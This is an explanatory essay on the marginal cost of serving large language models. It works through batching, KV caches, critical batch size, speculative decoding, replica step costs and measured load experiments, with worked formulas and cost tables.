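# The marginal cost of serving large language models: why one more user is not free

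## Fixed, marginal and step costs, and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one *token* at a time. A token is often part of a word, and operators measure their work and bill customers by the token. The largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer, so companies run them on specialised chips in data centres and answer requests over the internet. Engineers call this *inference*, or serving. The marginal cost of serving is what one more request or user adds to the operator's total cost.

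Industry analysts disagree about whether that cost is significant. In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, wrote that "marginal costs now exist again". Internet companies had built their businesses on serving each additional user at no extra cost, and O'Laughlin expected this to end as models computed longer to reach better answers. Ben Thompson discussed the passage in April 2026, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, and disagreed. He argued that the operator has already bought the chips, that electricity costs a fraction of what they do, and that nobody who owns such chips leaves them idle to save on power.

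Thompson treats the supply of chips as fixed and asks what one more token adds to the cost, while O'Laughlin considers companies that must keep buying chips as use grows. Much of the argument about what AI costs similarly comes from holding different things fixed, so it helps to define the terms first.

### One bus, then two

Suppose a company runs a fifty-seat bus. The bus and its driver cost $500 a day, and each passenger adds $1 for fuel and ticketing.

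| Passengers a day | Buses | Total cost | Average cost | Added by the last passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $510 | $51.00 | $1 |
| 50 | 1 | $550 | $11.00 | $1 |
| 51 | 2 | $1,051 | $20.61 | $501 |
| 100 | 2 | $1,100 | $11.00 | $1 |

The $500 is a *fixed cost* because the company pays it whether ten people ride or fifty. *Average cost* is the total divided by the number of passengers, and it falls from $51 to $11 as the bus fills because more passengers share the $500. The bus is also a *step cost*, since its cost stays flat over a range of use and then jumps at the fifty-first passenger. Penn State's *6.4 Cost Behavior*, an accounting textbook chapter, gives the example of a quality inspector who can check 80 units in a shift. Beyond 80, the firm pays overtime or hires a second inspector, and if it hires and demand then falls back, it must still pay a salary it does not need.

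*Short-run marginal cost* is the cost of one more passenger when the number of buses cannot change. Here that is $1, as long as there is a free seat. In *Portfolio Short Run Marginal Cost of Electricity Supply*, a paper from Western Australia's economic regulator, McHugh (2008) explains that a firm faces a short-run decision whenever it is committed to a quantity of some input that it cannot swap for another. The short run may therefore last an afternoon or several years.

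*Long-run marginal cost* is the cost of one more passenger when the company can adjust its fleet. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Network tariffs and long run marginal cost* (2021) describes it as the forward-looking costs that respond to demand, which can include investment in capacity for a growing peak. If ridership rises permanently, every fifty extra passengers need another bus, so each adds $550 divided by fifty, or $11. The $11 figure is the one to use for planning, because $1 is too low for lasting growth and $501 includes the full cost of a bus that forty-nine other passengers will also use.

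If the bus is full and there is no second bus, carrying a newcomer means leaving somebody behind. If that person would have paid $15, the company gives up $15. Economists call this an *opportunity cost* and count it as a real cost, even though the company receives no invoice for it. This situation is usual for anything a seller cannot store. *Optimal wholesale pricing and investment generation*, a work on electricity markets, draws the parallel with hotel rooms and plane tickets, where the price is close to variable cost when there is spare capacity and rises to what the marginal customer will pay when there is none.

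An hour of unused time on the chips that serve language models is also lost for good. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, models an operator that sets prices every fifteen minutes. Over so short a period, the cost of the chips is sunk and doesn't affect the pricing decision. While the fleet has room, a token costs only the energy to produce it. Once the fleet is full, the cost of a token also includes a scarcity rent, the value of the other work those chips could have done.

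Thompson reaches much the same conclusion. Stratechery gives the example of Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, grew less than investors expected because the company had given chips to its own products and researchers instead. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the growth figure would have been over 40% had all the newly installed chips gone to Azure. Thompson's position is therefore that a token costs next to nothing in cash but, during a shortage, quite a lot in forgone business.

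### Cost per token is usually an average

Most of the figures that circulate in public are average costs. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, computes "cost per million tokens" by dividing what a chip costs per hour by the tokens it produces in that hour. The result changes with use, like the bus fare in the table. For a chip that costs $2.75 an hour, it is about 76 cents per million tokens if the chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, and $7.64 if it produces 100.

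Real spreads are wider still. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a study of serving costs in which a million output tokens from identical hardware, NVIDIA's H100 chip, cost between $0.21 and $15.25, depending on how busy it was. The high figure is not the cost of one more request. It reflects a nearly empty server, where the cost per token is high but another request adds the least cost.

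Matsuoka's figures also support Thompson's claim that electricity is a small part of the bill. The calculation spreads the purchase price of the hardware over four years, then adds power and an allowance for operations. For a new top-end chip in 2026 (NVIDIA's GB300), the total is roughly $2.75 an hour, of which electricity is about 15 cents. Some of that electricity cost doesn't depend on use, since a chip with a model loaded draws power even while idle.

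Matsuoka uses "marginal cost" for all the costs that remain once the owner has paid for the hardware. That is a sensible floor for deciding whether to keep an old machine switched on. But it includes 25 cents an hour for operations, which the owner pays however many requests come in, so it is well above what one more request adds.

### Why an answer is not a copy

Ordinary software led people to expect that the next user is free. A company writes a program once, and each customer receives a copy of the finished file. Similarly, a web server looks up text that mostly exists already and sends it out, though hosting still costs something. An example from AccountingCoach, an accounting course, is a hypothetical website whose hosting costs $20 a month for up to 999 visits, $50 for up to 2,999, and $300 for 10,000 to 24,999. These are also step costs, but near the top of the last range each visit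 costs little more than a cent.

The operator's machines have to compute each answer afresh, because it depends on everything in the request and there is no finished file to send. The buyer cannot do much to spread the cost either. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, points out that a token, unlike an e-book or a software licence, cannot be stored or resold, because producing it and consuming it are the same event.

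The amount of work is also much greater. A model consists of billions of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, and each one in use requires a multiplication and an addition for every token. GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for any given token. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which computes with only some of its parameters at a time but has to keep all of them in memory. Using 40 billion parameters takes about 80 billion operations per token, or 80 trillion for a thousand-token answer, not counting the work of relating each token to those before it.

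A model's output is digital and needs no raw material, like software, but each unit of output takes machine time, as in a factory. Whether that time costs the operator anything extra depends on what happens inside the server.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Before any request arrives, the operator loads the model's weights into the memory of one or more chips. One loaded copy, together with the chips that hold it, is called a *replica*. A small model fits on a single chip, but GLM-5.2 at a common level of precision takes up about 750 gigabytes, so one replica needs roughly ten H100s or three GB300s. Loading takes seconds to minutes, so the operator cannot start a new replica for each new user.

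Suppose a user pastes in an 8,000-token contract and asks for a summary, which takes 1,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a request of this size on Kimi K2.6, a downloadable trillion-parameter model, running on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips.

The first stage is *prefill*. The replica processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel. Because it applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once, it spends its time on arithmetic, and the speed of the chips' calculating units sets the pace. On paper the whole contract takes the rack about a millisecond. (Real hardware falls short of the paper figures. When Epoch AI fitted its model to measured runs, it found chips achieving about 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated memory speed.)

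Prefill produces the *KV cache* (KV stands for keys and values), which stores intermediate results for every token so far. The model needs these results to relate each new token to the earlier text. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the contract for each token of the summary. The cache takes up about 280 megabytes of memory for this request and grows with each token of the answer.

In the next stage, *decode*, the model writes its answer. It produces one token, appends it to the text and uses the longer text to produce the next, repeating this a thousand times for a thousand-token answer. The steps cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before. At every step the chips must fetch the conversation's cache and the model's weights, which take up 500 gigabytes in this example, from memory. With one user, they then do only one token's worth of arithmetic, so the parts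 of the chip that calculate are idle most of the time. Decode is limited by *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data moves from memory to those parts.

Operators serve many people at once because fetching 500 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one person would be very wasteful. The requests that a replica processes together are called a *batch*. At each step, the chips fetch the weights once and use them to advance every request in the batch by one token. An additional request adds only its own cache to the data fetched, which is less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. This is the main reason one more request on a running server can cost so little. Operators can also use the calculating units that sit idle during decode to start the prefill of newly arrived requests.

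Requests do not have to start or finish together, because they can join or leave the batch at any step. A longer text needs a larger cache, so requests take up different amounts of memory, and each takes up more as its answer grows. Each added request also slows the others slightly, because the chips have more caches to read at each step.

Memory and speed both limit the size of a batch. The caches have to fit in memory beside the weights, and an operator that promises a certain speed has to stop adding requests before the steps become too slow. In Zhu's simulated fleet, batches serving people waiting at a screen reach the speed limit before they run out of memory, while for work that can wait hours the operator can fill the batch until memory runs out. Past either limit, the next request must queue or the operator needs another replica.

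### Costs that one more user does not change

Training a model, the long computation that sets its parameters, is expensive. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. That cost does not change when one more person asks a question. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) makes the usual distinction between training as a one-time fixed investment and inference as a continuing expense. Training is not strictly a one-time cost, because the leading companies train new models all the time, but a cost can recur without being marginal. A bus company, for example, pays its driver every day, and the pay does not depend on whether one more passenger boards.

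The same goes for researchers' salaries and failed experiments. Staff who keep the servers running are a partial exception. A bigger fleet needs more of them, so some of their pay belongs in the long-run cost of growth.

Because of these costs, a company can lose billions in a year even if every request it serves brings in more than it costs to serve. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that AI labs have to subsidise training with income from serving, and that selling tokens could be good business even while the company as a whole loses money. Dividing the company's loss by its number of users gives an average, which doesn't show whether one more user would add to the loss. Cheap serving doesn't show that the company is financially healthy either.

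Prices do not establish marginal cost, because a seller may also use them to recover the cost of training. Among 18 models, Du finds that a 1% higher training cost goes with a price about 0.43% higher. The sample is small, and the result is no longer significant at the usual threshold under a stricter test, so it is weak evidence of how much training cost ends up in the price. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer and one of the cheapest sellers of its own models, provides more direct evidence that price can far exceed cost. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* cites a profit margin for it of 545% over cost, which would mean that even the lowest price on the market can be several times what the tokens cost to serve.

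## The cost of one more request on a server that is already running

When the number of servers is fixed, one more request takes up some time on machines already running. How much time depends on how many requests they are already processing, because all the requests in a batch share each fetch of the model's weights, but each request needs its own arithmetic.

### One chip and short texts

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) turns this into a formula, starting with the simplest case. The model fits on one chip, the texts are short enough that their caches hardly matter, and the model is *dense*, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each and the batch holds b requests. Each second, the chip reads W bytes from memory and performs C arithmetic operations.

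At each step of decode the chip reads all the weights once, which takes pN/W seconds whatever the size of the batch. It also does two operations per parameter for each request, which takes 2Nb/C seconds. Both can go on at the same time, so the step lasts as long as the slower one:

step time = max( pN/W , 2Nb/C )

Each step produces one token for every request in the batch, so dividing by b gives the chip time that each token takes up:

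chip time per token = max( pN/(bW) , 2N/C )

The first term falls as the batch grows, while the second stays the same. The two are equal at the *critical batch size*, beyond which a larger batch no longer makes tokens cheaper:

critical b = pC/(2W)

N cancels out, so in this simple case the critical batch size depends on the chip and the numerical precision but not on the size of the model. At 16-bit precision (two bytes per parameter), an H100 performs about a million billion operations per second and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so its critical batch size is about 300. Halving the precision doesn't change this number, because it halves the bytes to read but doubles the speed of the arithmetic.

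A model with 8 billion parameters has 16 gigabytes of weights, which the H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read for each token it generates. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds per token. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, serving a single user therefore costs $2.69 per million tokens. With 100 users, the cost per million tokens falls to under 3 cents, and from about 300 users onwards it is just under 1 cent.

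Adding a 101st request to a batch of 100 leaves the step at 4.8 milliseconds, so its marginal cost is zero. Past 300 requests, each additional one adds 0.016 milliseconds to the step, which equals the average time per request. A bigger batch then slows everyone down without lowering that average, so Erdil recommends sending the surplus to another replica.

Larger models run on several chips, which have to exchange results at every layer. This traffic grows with the batch, so the best batch size is often smaller than the critical size. When Erdil accounts for this traffic and weighs speed against cost, the best batch size for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s is about 127 requests.

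### Each request brings its own cache

The extra request added no time only because the simple case left out the KV cache, which the chip must read for each request at every step. If each request's cache takes up k bytes, the memory side of the formula becomes (pN + kb)/W, and one more request adds k/W to the time of each step even when the batch is small.

Epoch AI's example of Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack, again with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, shows the size of this term. Together the chips read 576 terabytes per second, so fetching 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per step, or 868 milliseconds over the thousand steps of an answer. Reading one request's cache adds only about 0.5 milliseconds over those steps.

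Each request also needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for prefill and 0.5 for decode. Because the rack fits prefill in beside decode, piece by piece (*chunked prefill*), memory and arithmetic work at the same time, and the one with more to do determines how long the batch takes:

batch time = max( 869 + 0.5b , 1.5b ) milliseconds

| Requests in the batch (b) | Batch time | Average per request | Added by one more request |
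|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 870 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 10 | 874 ms | 87 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 100 | 919 ms | 9.2 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 500 | 1,119 ms | 2.2 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 1,000 | 1,500 ms | 1.5 ms | 1.5 ms |

At 100 requests, the average time per request is eighteen times the time that one more request adds. The new request's 8,000 input tokens add almost nothing because the arithmetic units have spare capacity. Once the batch reaches about 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and from then on the average and marginal times are both 1.5 milliseconds. Longer contexts lower that threshold, to 130 requests with 25,000 input tokens each.

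Epoch AI derives a time of 0.3 milliseconds per request for decode arithmetic but uses 0.5 in its combined formula. With 0.3, the critical batch size would be about 1,090, and each request beyond that would add 1.3 milliseconds. Below 870 requests, using 0.3 would change nothing, because memory limits the speed there.

### From the ideal rack to dollars

These times assume that the chips reach their rated speeds and never wait for each other. Epoch AI found that its model overestimated performance fivefold on average when compared with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. To correct for this, it used the lower speeds mentioned earlier, 65% of the rated figure for arithmetic and 30% for memory, and added a delay of 5 milliseconds to every step.

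With those corrections in the formula above, a batch of 100 takes about 8.1 seconds instead of 0.9. The time added by one more request rises to 1.7 milliseconds, about three times as much as on the ideal rack. The average rises to 81 milliseconds per request, nearly nine times as much, mainly because the 5-millisecond delay occurs once per step however many requests share it. Arithmetic also becomes the bottleneck at a larger batch size, several thousand requests. These figures are rough, because the three corrections also absorb effects that the model leaves out, and they may differ from one type of machine to another.

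Rental prices give an idea of what the milliseconds are worth. In February 2026 the newsletter writer mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference*, quoted $6.88 an hour for one H100 rented on demand from Amazon's cloud, and a little over $1 for a chip on a three-year reservation. If the rack's 72 chips cost as much as H100s, it would rent for about $495 an hour on demand or $72 reserved. At 100 requests per batch, a million requests of this size would then cost:

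| | At the average cost | At the marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rack, reserved | $184 | $10 |
| Ideal rack, on demand | $1,265 | $69 |
| Corrected rack, reserved | $1,610 | $33 |
| Corrected rack, on demand | $11,100 | $230 |

The rack's chips are newer and faster than H100s and probably rent for more, so the amounts are likely too low, but the ratio of average to marginal cost does not depend on the rent.

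The marginal column shows an opportunity cost, not an extra payment. It gives the value of the rack time a request uses, and the operator loses that value only if something else could have used the time.

### Measured costs on two chips

Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured a cost curve on real hardware. They work for a Chinese health software company and used its own test, WiNEval, which consists of 2,993 medical requests such as exam questions, diagnoses and corrections to clinical texts. They ran the whole test on two NVIDIA A800 chips, an older type, and varied the number of requests that the server handled at once. They put the pair at $1.58 an hour for depreciation, electricity and maintenance. The results for the company's 30-billion-parameter model, WiNGPT-3.5, were:

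| Requests at once | Time for the test | Cost | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,034 s | $0.89 | 57 |
| 16 | 1,099 s | $0.48 | 43 |
| 32 | 864 s | $0.38 | 28 |
| 48 | 774 s | $0.34 | 21 |
| 64 | 599 s | $0.26 | 19 |
| 128 | 668 s | $0.29 | 10 |

Going from 8 to 48 requests made the same test 2.6 times cheaper. Part of that saving was chance, because the model wrote 17% more text in the run with 8 requests. Per output token, the test became 2.2 times cheaper. WiNGPT-2.7, an earlier model, gives a cleaner comparison because its output hardly varied between runs. It became three times cheaper, with the cost falling from $0.61 to $0.20.

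The speeds in the last column also give an estimate of the marginal cost. Each user waited about 17 milliseconds per token with 8 requests on the server and about 47 milliseconds with 48, so each of the 40 extra requests added roughly 0.7 milliseconds to the wait. The average server time per token was 2.2 milliseconds with 8 requests and 1.0 with 48. One more request therefore added server time equal to about a third of the average on the lightly loaded server and about three quarters of it on the busier one.

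That is well below the average but far from free, and the gap is much narrower than on the Kimi rack. One likely reason is that WiNGPT-3.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. While the batch is small, each new request uses parts of the model that the others do not, so the chips have to read those parts too.

Of the settings Zhuang and colleagues tried, 48 requests was the cheapest that met their latency target of more than 20 tokens per second for a doctor waiting at a screen. The run with 64 requests missed that target but finished sooner and cost less, so their figures do not quite support their description of 48 as the point after which performance drops sharply.

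Going from 64 to 128 requests barely changed the cost per output token but halved each user's speed, as the theory predicts for a batch beyond the critical size. But the paper reports only one run for each setting, and the cost per token for Qwen3-30B, a model with the same architecture, kept falling up to 128 requests. The results are therefore good evidence that cost per token falls as requests are added, but not for where it levels off.

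### Everyone else waits a little longer

A new request also slows everyone else in the batch. On the ideal Kimi rack with 100 requests, it delays each of the other answers by half a millisecond, or 50 milliseconds in total. With 1,000 requests, it delays each by 1.5 milliseconds. Nobody would notice a delay that short, but the delays add up to 1.5 seconds, which is as long as the whole batch takes.

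Up to a point, larger batches are worth the longer wait. Going from 100 requests to 870 lengthens the wait for an answer from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds and cuts the rack time per request to a sixth. Doubling the batch from there would double the wait without further reducing the rack time per request.

An operator can also keep the batch small and sell faster responses. The corrected Kimi rack gives a rough estimate of the added cost. It can serve about 10,000 requests at once at 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users find acceptable. Each request then uses 2.8 milliseconds of rack time. To serve everyone two and a half times faster, the operator has to cut the batch to about 2,100, which raises rack time to 5.4 milliseconds per request and nearly doubles the cost.

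### What the laboratories charge for speed

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge exactly double for their fast modes. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave these rates in November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in dollars per million tokens of input and output:

| Service | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (answers come later) | $4 / $20 | $4 / $20 |
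| Standard | $8 / $40 | $8 / $40 |
| Fast | $16 / $80 | $16 / $80 |
| Ultrafast | not offered | $24 / $120, rising to $48 / $240 in March 2027 |

Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second for double the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives the same figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and promises steadier speed when demand peaks. It gives no guaranteed speed for GPT-6.2 Astra.

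Neither company discloses its batch sizes. In *fast mode*, a help page for its programming tool, Anthropic attributes the speed to a configuration of the same model that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency". It recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long, unattended tasks. mlechner thinks the difference comes from the batch size and which requests the server takes first.

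Two details fit that explanation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode*, the mode mainly speeds up token generation rather than shortening the wait for the first token. A smaller decode batch would have the same effect. The two speeds also keep separate caches, so they may well run on separate replicas.

These prices are not a reliable measure of what speed costs to provide, though, even if they agree with the Kimi estimate. When Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold gain (Willison, 2026). A discount halved that price for the first days. The multiple has since fallen to two, and the extra cost of speed seems unlikely to have fallen that far in nine months. At least one of the two multiples probably reflected what customers would pay more than what the speed cost to provide.

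The discount for waiting is also larger than batching alone would explain. On the corrected Kimi rack, going from 10,000 requests to an unlimited batch would save less than a fifth, yet both companies take half off. The rest of the discount may come from running this work when the machines would otherwise be idle. OpenAI also offers intermediate discounts of 30% for customers who can wait up to two hours and 40% for those who can wait up to eight.

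Ultrafast service may depend on different hardware. OpenAI introduced it for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Ultrafast mode preview*, using Cerebras chips that produced up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. mlechner argues that operators cannot reach such speeds on ordinary chips by adjusting the batch.

### Drafting several tokens at once

Operators can also speed up an answer without shrinking the batch as much. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The server keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails, replaces that one with a token from the large model, and starts again.

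The check compares the probabilities that the large and small models assign to each drafted token. If the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's, the server accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. With the right rule for sampling a replacement when a token is rejected, the text follows exactly the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone, so quality does not suffer.

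Erdil tested pairs of models from the Llama family and found that the larger model typically accepts 70% to 90% of the drafted tokens. At an 80% acceptance rate and four tokens per draft, each pass yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 tokens on average, so the server reads the weights and caches once for nearly three tokens instead of once for each token.

Drafting requires extra arithmetic because the large model has to check four tokens to gain three. This adds no time while the calculating units are idle, but it does once they are busy. In the example of the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, ignoring the small model's own work, drafting lowers the critical batch size from 300 to about 75. It cuts the chip time per token by two thirds in small batches. Above roughly 220 requests, it uses more chip time per token than ordinary decode, so an operator running batches that large does better to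 switch it off.

Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decoding speed at a given batch size. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably use the technique already, in which case their standard speeds include this gain.

In Erdil's full model, the operator uses most of the benefit to increase speed. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the preferred batch shrinks from 127 requests to 73, and each user's speed rises from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost per token. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the batch shrinks from 80 requests to 26, and each user's speed rises from 35 to 71 tokens per second, but the cost per token rises by 12%.

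## How cost rises in steps as users are added

Once a replica has no room for another request, the operator has to add a second replica, and the total cost jumps. Each jump is larger if a replica needs more chips, and jumps are less frequent if each replica can serve more users.

### The smallest unit an operator can add

A replica has to hold all of the model's weights, so the model's size sets the smallest unit of capacity. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one H100 with plenty of room for caches. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 400 gigabytes even at 4-bit precision, which would fill five 80-gigabyte H100s and leave no room for caches. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) therefore treats a standard server, or *node*, of eight H100s as the least an operator can buy. A node costs about $350,000.

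The weights of Kimi K3, a downloadable model released in July 2026, take up 1,561 gigabytes. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of the serving program vLLM, the model barely fits on a node of eight NVIDIA B300 chips and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes in total, 121 too few to hold the weights, so the operator has to double the number of chips.

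Some operators choose a larger unit than the minimum. NVIDIA publishes setups for Kimi K3 that run prefill and decode on separate replicas and use 16 or 48 chips in total, depending on the chip type. DeepSeek's decode unit uses 144 chips, which is worthwhile only with thousands of simultaneous users.

### Capital and electricity

Yuan and Long spread the $350,000 for their node over two years of continuous use, which comes to about $20 an hour. The node draws 5 kilowatts, which adds $1 an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is therefore 5% of a total of about $21 an hour. Two years is a short life for a server, and Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip, so their hourly capital cost may be too high. Over four years, the total would be about $11 an hour, and electricity would be 9% of it.

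Epoch AI finds a similar split for a whole data centre. It models a site with one gigawatt of NVIDIA's GB200 racks and estimates that it costs $8.5 billion a year, including the building, staff and taxes. Its assumptions about power use and prices imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. If the computing equipment lasts three years, the total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls below 5%. If it lasts seven years, the total is $7 billion and electricity's share is about 8%.

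Only part of a chip's power draw depends on how many requests it is handling. *inference-fleet-sim* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a power curve fitted to measurements of H100s. On that curve, a chip draws 304 watts with one request in progress, 540 with 48 and 583 with 128. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, going from 1 request to 128 adds less than 6 cents an hour to the electricity bill for a chip that costs about $2.60 an hour to own and run. Adding the chip therefore accounts for almost all of the cost.

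Companies that rent chips pay for capital and electricity in a single hourly price. They can give up a chip when demand falls, while owners are committed for years. But renters also have to add capacity in whole units.

### From users to servers

Suppose that n requests are in progress at once, that one replica can handle at most m, and that a replica costs c dollars an hour. Then

cost per hour = c × ⌈n / m⌉

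where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. If a $21 node can handle 100 requests at once, any number from 1 to 100 costs $21 an hour, and the 101st raises the cost to $42.

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, use a version of this calculation that rounds up twice. They divide the size of the model by the memory of a chip to get the number of chips per replica. They then divide the tokens that users need by the tokens a replica can process to get the number of replicas. They point out that the formula overestimates the number of chips because their estimate of a replica's speed ignores batching. The formula also leaves out the memory needed for caches, which lowers the estimate.

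Input and output tokens put different loads on a replica. In *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, Liu and Hu (2026) therefore calculate how many replicas each requires and use the larger number. They assume that a replica can process 8,000 input tokens and generate 500 output tokens per second. Their simulated requests average 622 input tokens and 244 output tokens. At 15 requests per second, the input requires two replicas and the output requires eight, so the operator has to run eight.

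The step formula counts requests in progress, but an operator usually knows how many users it has. *Little's law*, a result from queueing theory, connects the two:

requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each one takes

If 3,000 people are using a chatbot and each sends a message every two minutes, 25 requests arrive per second. If each request takes four seconds to answer, 100 are in progress at any moment. If answers take twice as long, twice as many requests are in progress, even if nobody sends more messages. Most of a service's subscribers are not using it at a given time, and the number who are changes over the day.

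Because each added request slows the others, requests in progress can grow faster than the number of users.

### Memory, arithmetic and the latency target

A replica's limit, m, is whichever of three limits it reaches first.

Memory limits how many caches fit beside the weights. Based on figures from AMD (2026), eight of its MI355X chips holding Kimi K3 have room for about seven conversations of a million tokens each, before setting aside the software's working memory. Liu and Hu note that vLLM, the serving program, admits a new request only when enough cache memory is free, so a request may have to wait even when the chip's computing units are idle.

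*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) calculates the highest request rate a replica can sustain with a given amount of cache memory. In a test on eight A100 chips, each running a copy of Llama 3 8B, the prediction was within about 3% of the measured rate. In one case the eight chips together completed 26.7 requests per second. When 40 or more arrived per second, the queue grew steadily.

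The arithmetic limit is the critical batch size, beyond which more requests only lengthen everyone's wait.

The *latency target* is the longest delay that the operator accepts before the first token and between later ones. It usually takes effect before the replica is completely busy, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and sometimes have to queue. *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* (2026) approximates the average wait for the first token as

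T + rT² / (2(1 − rT))

where T is the time that prefill takes and r is the number of requests arriving per second. The product rT is the share of the time that the replica spends on prefill. If prefill takes 20 milliseconds, the average request queues for 10 milliseconds when the replica is busy half the time, 90 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time, and almost a second at 99%.

Operators therefore plan for less than full use. Chen and colleagues cap it at 85%, but even that can be too high. In one of their simulations, 24 H100s served a mix of short requests and programming tasks lasting up to five minutes. The GPUs missed a one-second target at only about 30% use because the long tasks held up the short ones.

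### Patil's load experiment

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how the cost per token changes as a server fills up. Matsuoka's range of $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens comes from this experiment.

Patil rented a node with two H100s from Microsoft's cloud and tested three models on it: Llama 3.1 8B, which is dense, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model ran at 16-bit and 8-bit precision and at seven rates from 1 to 200 requests per second, for a total of 42 runs. Every request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Each run had 100 warm-up requests and 500 measured ones, arriving at random intervals.

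The node cost $13.96 an hour. Llama and Qwen needed only one of the two chips, so Patil charged them $6.98, on the assumption that somebody else was using the other. A company with the node to itself would have to double the costs for those models. The results for Llama at 16-bit precision were:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for first token | 99% of first tokens came within | Time per later token, for 99% of requests, at most |
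|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 38 ms | 54 ms | 7 ms |
| 5 | $1.54 | 44 ms | 713 ms | 16 ms |
| 10 | $0.79 | 49 ms | 85 ms | 12 ms |
| 25 | $0.37 | 114 ms | 259 ms | 38 ms |
| 50 | $0.32 | 418 ms | 995 ms | 71 ms |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2,561 ms | 5,011 ms | 76 ms |
| 200 | $0.31 | 3,748 ms | 7,437 ms | 77 ms |

At one request per second, the chip generates about 255 tokens per second because there are no more requests to serve. At its limit it generates 6,238, or 24 times as many, so each token costs a twenty-fourth as much. *Utilisation*, a server's throughput divided by its maximum throughput, is only 4% in the first case. Patil explains in *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* that the cost per token equals the cost at full load divided by utilisation, so a server at 25% utilisation produces tokens at four times the full-load cost. NVIDIA's monitoring tool can hide low utilisation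 because it reports the share of time in which the chip is doing anything at all, which can be high even with a single request.

The lowest cost in the table comes with waits that few people at a screen would accept. Patil therefore set an example target: for 99% of requests, the first token must arrive within 300 milliseconds and later tokens must take no more than 50 milliseconds each. The highest tested rate that met it was 25 requests per second, at a cost of $0.37, which is 18% above the minimum. (The run with 5 requests per second missed the target, but Patil puts this down to a few slow requests in a run that was not repeated. With 500 requests, the 99% figure depends on the slowest five or so.)

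The limit of 25 requests per second is approximate. Patil tested no rate between 25 and 50, so the true limit could be higher. It could also be slightly lower, because 25 answers per second at 256 tokens each is 6,400 tokens per second, more than the chip generated in any of the Llama runs at this precision. At 25 requests per second, 500 requests arrive in 20 seconds, which may be too short for a queue to build up.

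The other models followed the same pattern:

| Model and precision | Chips | Highest tested rate within the target | Cost at that rate | Lowest cost at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 1 | 25 per second | $0.37 | $0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 1 | 25 per second | $0.34 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B, 16-bit | 1 | 25 per second | $0.41 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B, 8-bit | 1 | 50 per second | $0.26 | $0.21 |
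| Mixtral 8x7B, 16-bit | 2 | 10 per second | $1.67 | $0.87 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 8-bit | 2 | 25 per second | $0.73 | $0.52 |

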